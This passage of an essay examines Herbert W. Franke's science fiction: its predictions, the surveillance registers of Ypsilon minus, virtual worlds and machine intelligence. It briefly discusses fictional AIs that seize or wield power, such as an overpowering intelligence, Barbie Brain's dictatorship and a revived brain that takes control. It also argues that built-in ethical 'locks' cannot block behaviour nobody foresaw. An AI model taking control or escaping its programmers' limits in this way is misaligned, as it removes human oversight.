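Esselborn gave Sohn and Becker a mixed account of fiction's record at prediction. He credits Steinmüller with the view that writers can extrapolate some trends, such as faster aircraft and smaller computers, but that sudden jumps and surprises, known as wild cards, keep interrupting these trends. Aircraft are a poor example, because today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Ernst Jünger imagined something like a smartphone in *Heliopolis*, but Esselborn says nobody foresaw the internet as the great communication machine it became. Some predictions may also have come true partly because the fiction inspired people to build what it described. Kurd Laßwitz, a German pioneer of the genre, put a space station in a novel, and Esselborn says this encouraged the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun to work on one.

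Franke could accept nearly all of this. He and Esselborn disagree more about what a scenario is for. Esselborn doubts that direct recommendations suit a story, and thinks science fiction mainly gives orientation. Franke wanted his models to apply to particular decisions. Sohn had to press Esselborn on this, reminding him that Franke's novels also sketch how people might organise resistance.

Esselborn's remarks also suggest that the variety Franke valued in science fiction has gaps. Becker noted that 1950s utopias still had the standard family with three children, and Esselborn agreed that science fiction has foreseen little about how people live together. He said Franke was interested in society as a whole, not in how many children an average family has or how love relationships change. Franke's novels would therefore have been little help to an official in 1970 who needed to imagine smaller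 families when deciding how many teachers to train.

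## Warning, computers and artificial intelligence in his fiction and interviews

Most of Franke's novels feature the computer as an instrument of government, and Esselborn finds that computers play a part in practically all of his texts. Readers have often taken the books as warnings. Campoamor Stursberg calls Franke a subtle and often pessimistic moralist who warns against handing our identity over to machines, even where they appear to make life easier. In January 1984, at the start of the year in which Orwell set Nineteen Eighty-Four, APuZ (1984), a journal of West Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, included Franke among its contributors.

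Someone who warns points to a danger and assumes that the listener can still do something about it, so a gloomy story is not necessarily a warning. *Ypsilon minus* (1976) is the easiest test of whether Franke's novels are warnings in this sense. It closely follows his 1972 scheme of a measure, its effects on people, and a decision still open to the reader.

### The files in *Ypsilon minus*

In Franke's novel *Ypsilon Minus*, a central register ranks everybody. The publisher's description on BookBeat places the story in a city in the year 2000, only twenty-four years after the book came out. A registration office gives the index number "Ypsilon minus" to anyone who departs from the prescribed line. In Campoamor Stursberg's summary, the classes run from A, for the ruling elite, down to Y minus. Nobody seems to know exactly what the lowest class means, but everybody associates it with annulment.

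Franke shows the effects through Benedikt Erman, who works at the office. He checks and updates the files that the central computer assigns him, until it assigns him his own. Erman is terrified of ending up in the lowest class. He finds that three years of his life are missing from the record, investigates through forbidden channels, and learns that he once organised a resistance group. The authorities had caught its leaders and "reprogrammed" them. As his skill as a programmer comes back, Erman searches for lost documents that describe the whole structure of the computer system. Anyone who had them could dismantle the state's control.

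Outside the office, citizens perform the functions the state assigns them. Even reproduction and leisure follow a compulsory programme. Franke inserts official texts and decrees that set out how the authorities manipulate people, prevent revolts and correct disobedience. Esselborn notes in the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz that Franke often sets such invented documents apart graphically to convey how complex events are. The documents also suit a thought experiment, since the reader can compare the wording of a rule with what happens to Erman under it.

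West Germany faced such a decision at the time. In the early 1970s, the federal government wanted to give every resident an identification number that public offices could use to link their files. The Bundestag's legal committee rejected the number in 1976, the year the novel appeared. Franke may not have had this plan in mind, but a reader could easily have related the book to it.

The novel has a weakness as an argument against central files, though. Franke combines the register with a dictatorship, so the reader can't tell how much of the misery comes from each. A democracy with the same computer might treat Erman quite differently, and a dictatorship with paper files might treat him just as badly.

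The book is more useful for finding missing safeguards. Erman can't learn what his classification would mean. The state has altered both his record and his memory, so he has nothing of his own to check the file against. Only the lost documents explain how the system works. Someone drafting a law on registers could ask whether citizens may see their files and dispute entries, and whether anyone outside the office understands the machine.

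### Care, escape and resistance

In *The Orchid Cage* (1961), people seem to lose their independence without anybody terrorising them. Technology on Earth has reached an extreme, and people have become mere consumers of sensations. Science is a pastime, and teams compete for sport to find traces of alien civilisations. Two teams exploring a ruined city on an Earth-like planet are careless and even kill one another, but the dead soon reappear. Campoamor Stursberg explains that the explorers are androids. Their human users steer them from a distance and are permanently connected to a computer that passes sensations back to them.

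Esselborn counts *The Orchid Cage* among the novels in which "caring paternalism" keeps order in place of a dictator. He assigns these novels to Franke's later work, but *The Orchid Cage* was one of Franke's first two, so Franke had the idea from the start. In *Ypsilon minus* Franke combined care with dictatorship, and the compulsory leisure programme is part of both.

*The Orchid Cage* is harder to connect to a particular decision. A parliament can vote on an identification number, but a population would become helpless through comfort gradually, through many small conveniences that each look sensible. Campoamor Stursberg attributes to Franke the view that every advance has a point of no return, after which dependence is total. If so, a warning has to come before that point, when there are still few signs of dependence. The novel may also be less bleak than its premise. Once the players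 find records showing that the city's builders looked human, they really want to know what became of them.

According to Esselborn, this mixture of dystopia and hope is typical, so the novels are neither purely utopian nor purely dystopian. In the yearbook, he describes the usual plot, in which an inconspicuous person begins to doubt, then resists, alone or with an underground group, and the disturbance can change a rigid order. He finds this especially impressive in *Ypsilon minus*.

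The plots support his claim of a mixture, but they fit less well with his division between the escapes of the 1960s and the resistance of later decades. *The Ivory Tower* (1965) fits, since its rebels end up leaving Earth, but *The Glass Trap* (1962) does not. In Campoamor Stursberg's account, the soldier Phil Abersen can't bring himself to kill the dictator and sinks back into drugs, yet his resistance has raised doubts. Documents at the end show that the colony later broke out of its frozen order. *Sirius Transit* (1979) is the opposite exception, a later novel whose hero loses himself among perfect illusions. Franke evidently used both kinds of ending throughout.

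Esselborn also finds that Franke shows technology as ambivalent. In *Ypsilon minus*, the programming that controls citizens also gives Erman his means of resistance. *Zone Null* (1970) sets a "Free World" against a fully automated society, and a reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1974) asked which was more repressive. The automated zone feeds and amuses its people, while the Free World locks up the one explorer who returns from the zone. In *The Ivory Tower*, a successful revolt would only have replaced the computers with human dictators. The rebels fail partly because their own group depends on blind obedience, which no machine imposed.

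### What he said the novels were for

Franke told Kent in June 2022 that behind the plot he always showed "concrete dangers of our current society", exaggerated as if in a model of the future. In the best case, he added, this would lead people to think about their future and shape it. He gave Meier much the same reason that month, saying that literature can help people shape the future "instead of letting it just happen". It is fair to call such fiction a warning about dangers that already exist when the author writes.

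Two other remarks sound more detached. In the *Telepolis* headline that Art Meets Science lists, Franke says he has no intention of changing the world. In 2018 he told Sohn about a panel where one expert after another had complained about the dangers ahead. Franke, who spoke last, told them that he was only a science fiction author and that every new danger from technology gave him joy because it supplied material for his books. In the version that Becker and Sohn print, he then laughs and adds that the truth often lies in the middle.

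The joke on the panel doesn't contradict the serious statements, because a writer can enjoy a subject and still write about it for a serious purpose. But that enjoyment, like the needs of a plot, may lead novels to overrepresent disasters.

The *Telepolis* headline is harder to reconcile with the rest, because anyone who hopes that stories will help people shape the future wants some effect on the world. The most likely explanation is that Franke pointed out problems and left his readers to decide what to do about them. *Ypsilon minus* would fit this, since the search for the documents opens the way to a different society without supplying a plan for one. But editors choose headlines to attract attention, and one sentence shouldn't outweigh what Franke told Kent and Meier at greater length.

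Franke told both interviewers about meeting readers who had become scientists or engineers because of his books, and he offered this as evidence that the books had worked. This result fits his view that society should not leave new technologies to "technocrats, commerce and the military complex alone", though it seems odd for books that warn about technology. Erman, after all, can threaten the system because he knows how to program it. Readers whom the novels had put off science were less likely to come and thank Franke, however, so these meetings are weak evidence of the books' effect on readers in general.

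### Surveillance and virtual worlds

Franke told Meier that around 1960 he was already convinced that virtual worlds would become real and threaten people with perfect surveillance on a massive scale. He connected this fear with having lived under surveillance as a teenager during National Socialism.

In this case, a novel from the time confirms what Franke remembered in old age. In *The Mind Net* (1961), a panel of lawyers and psychiatrists has to assess the loyalty of a patient called Eric Frost. As Campoamor Stursberg describes it, a machine generates virtual realities in Frost's brain and analyses how he reacts to them. Whereas ordinary surveillance records what people have done, the mind net lets the authorities invent a temptation, such as a chance to flee, and see what a citizen would do. Frost's escape into the sewers with a woman who works at the clinic turns out to be another simulation,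 this time to test her obedience.

Franke nevertheless insisted that technology has no values of its own. When Kent objected that much now suggests otherwise, he replied, "It's humans that abuse it." That is true of the mind net in the sense that a state has to decide to use it. But a machine built to test loyalty has few innocent uses, and even an ordinary register can make later abuse much easier. Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for routine administration before the Second World War, and the German occupiers then used those records to find Jews. Blaming only the occupiers would be morally right, but it would not help an official decide which details to record. *Ypsilon minus* would help more than Franke's general statement does.

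In 2022 Franke spoke more warmly about virtual worlds than he had in his early novels. He hoped that social networks might develop into worlds in which people live and feel, and that individuals could then grow together into a stronger collective with closer relationships. People there might value one another's interests more than in the individualistic West. In the same answer he warned that perfect virtual worlds would give autocrats and dictators completely new ways to manipulate people. He did not tell Meier how to achieve the closeness without the manipulation. He told Kent only that "we need a mature society", one able to deal with such developments.

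He also asked Meier whether a constructed world must be second best and matter less than the reality around us. Norms and values adapt to technology, he argued, so we should be careful about judging possible futures by those of today. This is a problem for his own method, because readers of *The Orchid Cage* are supposed to recoil from people who live through a computer, and they can only do so with present-day values. If the players are content and their values have changed along with their lives, it is unclear what readers have learned, except that their own values are old-fashioned.

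Franke could answer that some objections still hold when values change, such as that the people in a virtual world don't know who runs it or can't leave. Both are true of Frost, and they count against the mind net whether or not he enjoys the simulation. The players in *The Orchid Cage* are a harder case, because they seem to have chosen their life.

From 2005, Franke and his wife, Susanne Päch, built an exhibition site on the virtual-world platform Active Worlds. They named it Z-Galaxy after the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, whom he had known. Slow networks and limited software hampered the work, and Franke told Meier he had learned that designing such a world in his head was "much easier". The illusions in his novels work perfectly from the first page, so he could not have learned from writing them what it is like to spend years with a technology that only partly works.

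### Thinking machines

Franke said much less about artificial intelligence than about computers in general. Most of his remarks are about people using computers to watch citizens, keep power and simulate reality. He told Kent that *The Orchid Cage* had already dealt with artificial intelligence, but Campoamor Stursberg's fairly detailed summary mentions no thinking machine, so he may have meant the automatic machinery behind the city. Even *Ypsilon minus* is an uncertain example, because BookBeat's description leaves open whether Erman's order to investigate himself is an error or the move of a hidden, inhuman intelligence. The clear examples are late works. *Sphinx_2* (2004) is about the development of an overpowering artificial intelligence, and in *Escape to Mars* (2007) one called Barbie Brain governs a centralised dictatorship.

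Outside his novels, Franke came closest to stating a view of machine thinking in his popular articles of 1970 on the cyborg, which Päch quotes from in art meets science's *Herbert W. Franke's Space Cyborg*. Franke defined thinking as a creative and purposeful process for solving problems, and observed that computers already performed many complicated thinking tasks. By that definition, a machine can think without being conscious. He also proposed that a cyborg should have an "ethical program", meaning that "locks are built in for certain types of behaviour".

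The locks raise a difficulty similar to the one planners face, because an engineer can block only behaviour that somebody has thought of, and a creative problem-solver is likely to find other kinds. Franke thought that travellers from other planets would probably be robots, cyborgs or converted creatures, and that their makers might not have ethical concerns like ours. The safety of such a being would then depend on whoever built it, which fits his later view that people are to blame for abuse.

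Franke welcomed autonomous machines in art. Ralf Bülow, writing in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, recalls an amusing vision from Franke's 1957 book on art and construction, in which a few dozen officials spend their days reading text generated by a computer. Two years later the mathematician Theo Lutz wrote a program that produced poetry on a Zuse computer. In 2022 Franke asked Kent whether a machine can become an artist and answered his own question, "I say: yes." He wanted to see how far artificial intelligence could go in making new art and had no interest in using it to imitate old masters.

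Franke's own words to Kent are better evidence of his view than Campoamor Stursberg's account, which attributes to him the opposite belief, that a work of art always comes from the human mind in the end. His words also fit his theory of art, since a work can engage the senses and the brain whoever or whatever made it.

In the 2018 conversation, Franke doubted that people could recognise all the dangers ahead, let alone solve the problems they did recognise. If he had any say, he told Sohn, he would try to raise human intelligence. As Becker and Sohn print his suggestions, this need not mean a single person, and could be a combination or perhaps "a kind of isolated brain". He would try to program it so that we could recognise the dangers to humanity and deal with them. He did not call this artificial intelligence, and a programmed brain could be biological, electronic or both.

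This is hard to reconcile with Campoamor Stursberg's claim that Franke always firmly opposed transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. It also recalls the opening of *The Mind Net*, published fifty-seven years earlier, in which explorers on a dead planet find brains preserved in an old laboratory and use a computer to revive one. The awakened mind takes control of everything, and the explorers realize too late what they have done. Franke did not mention the novel to Sohn or explain how his isolated brain would be safer.

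Somebody would also have to tell such a brain what counts as a danger. The rulers in *Ypsilon minus* would have named Erman as one. Franke wanted the brain because people overlook dangers, but its programmers would overlook some too. The brain could detect those only if it could go beyond its instructions, and then the programmers would have less control over it.

Franke doubted that anything of the kind could succeed in the near future. He now looks too cautious about machine intelligence, because the AI systems of 2026 solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But these systems have not yet shown that they can keep humanity out of danger.
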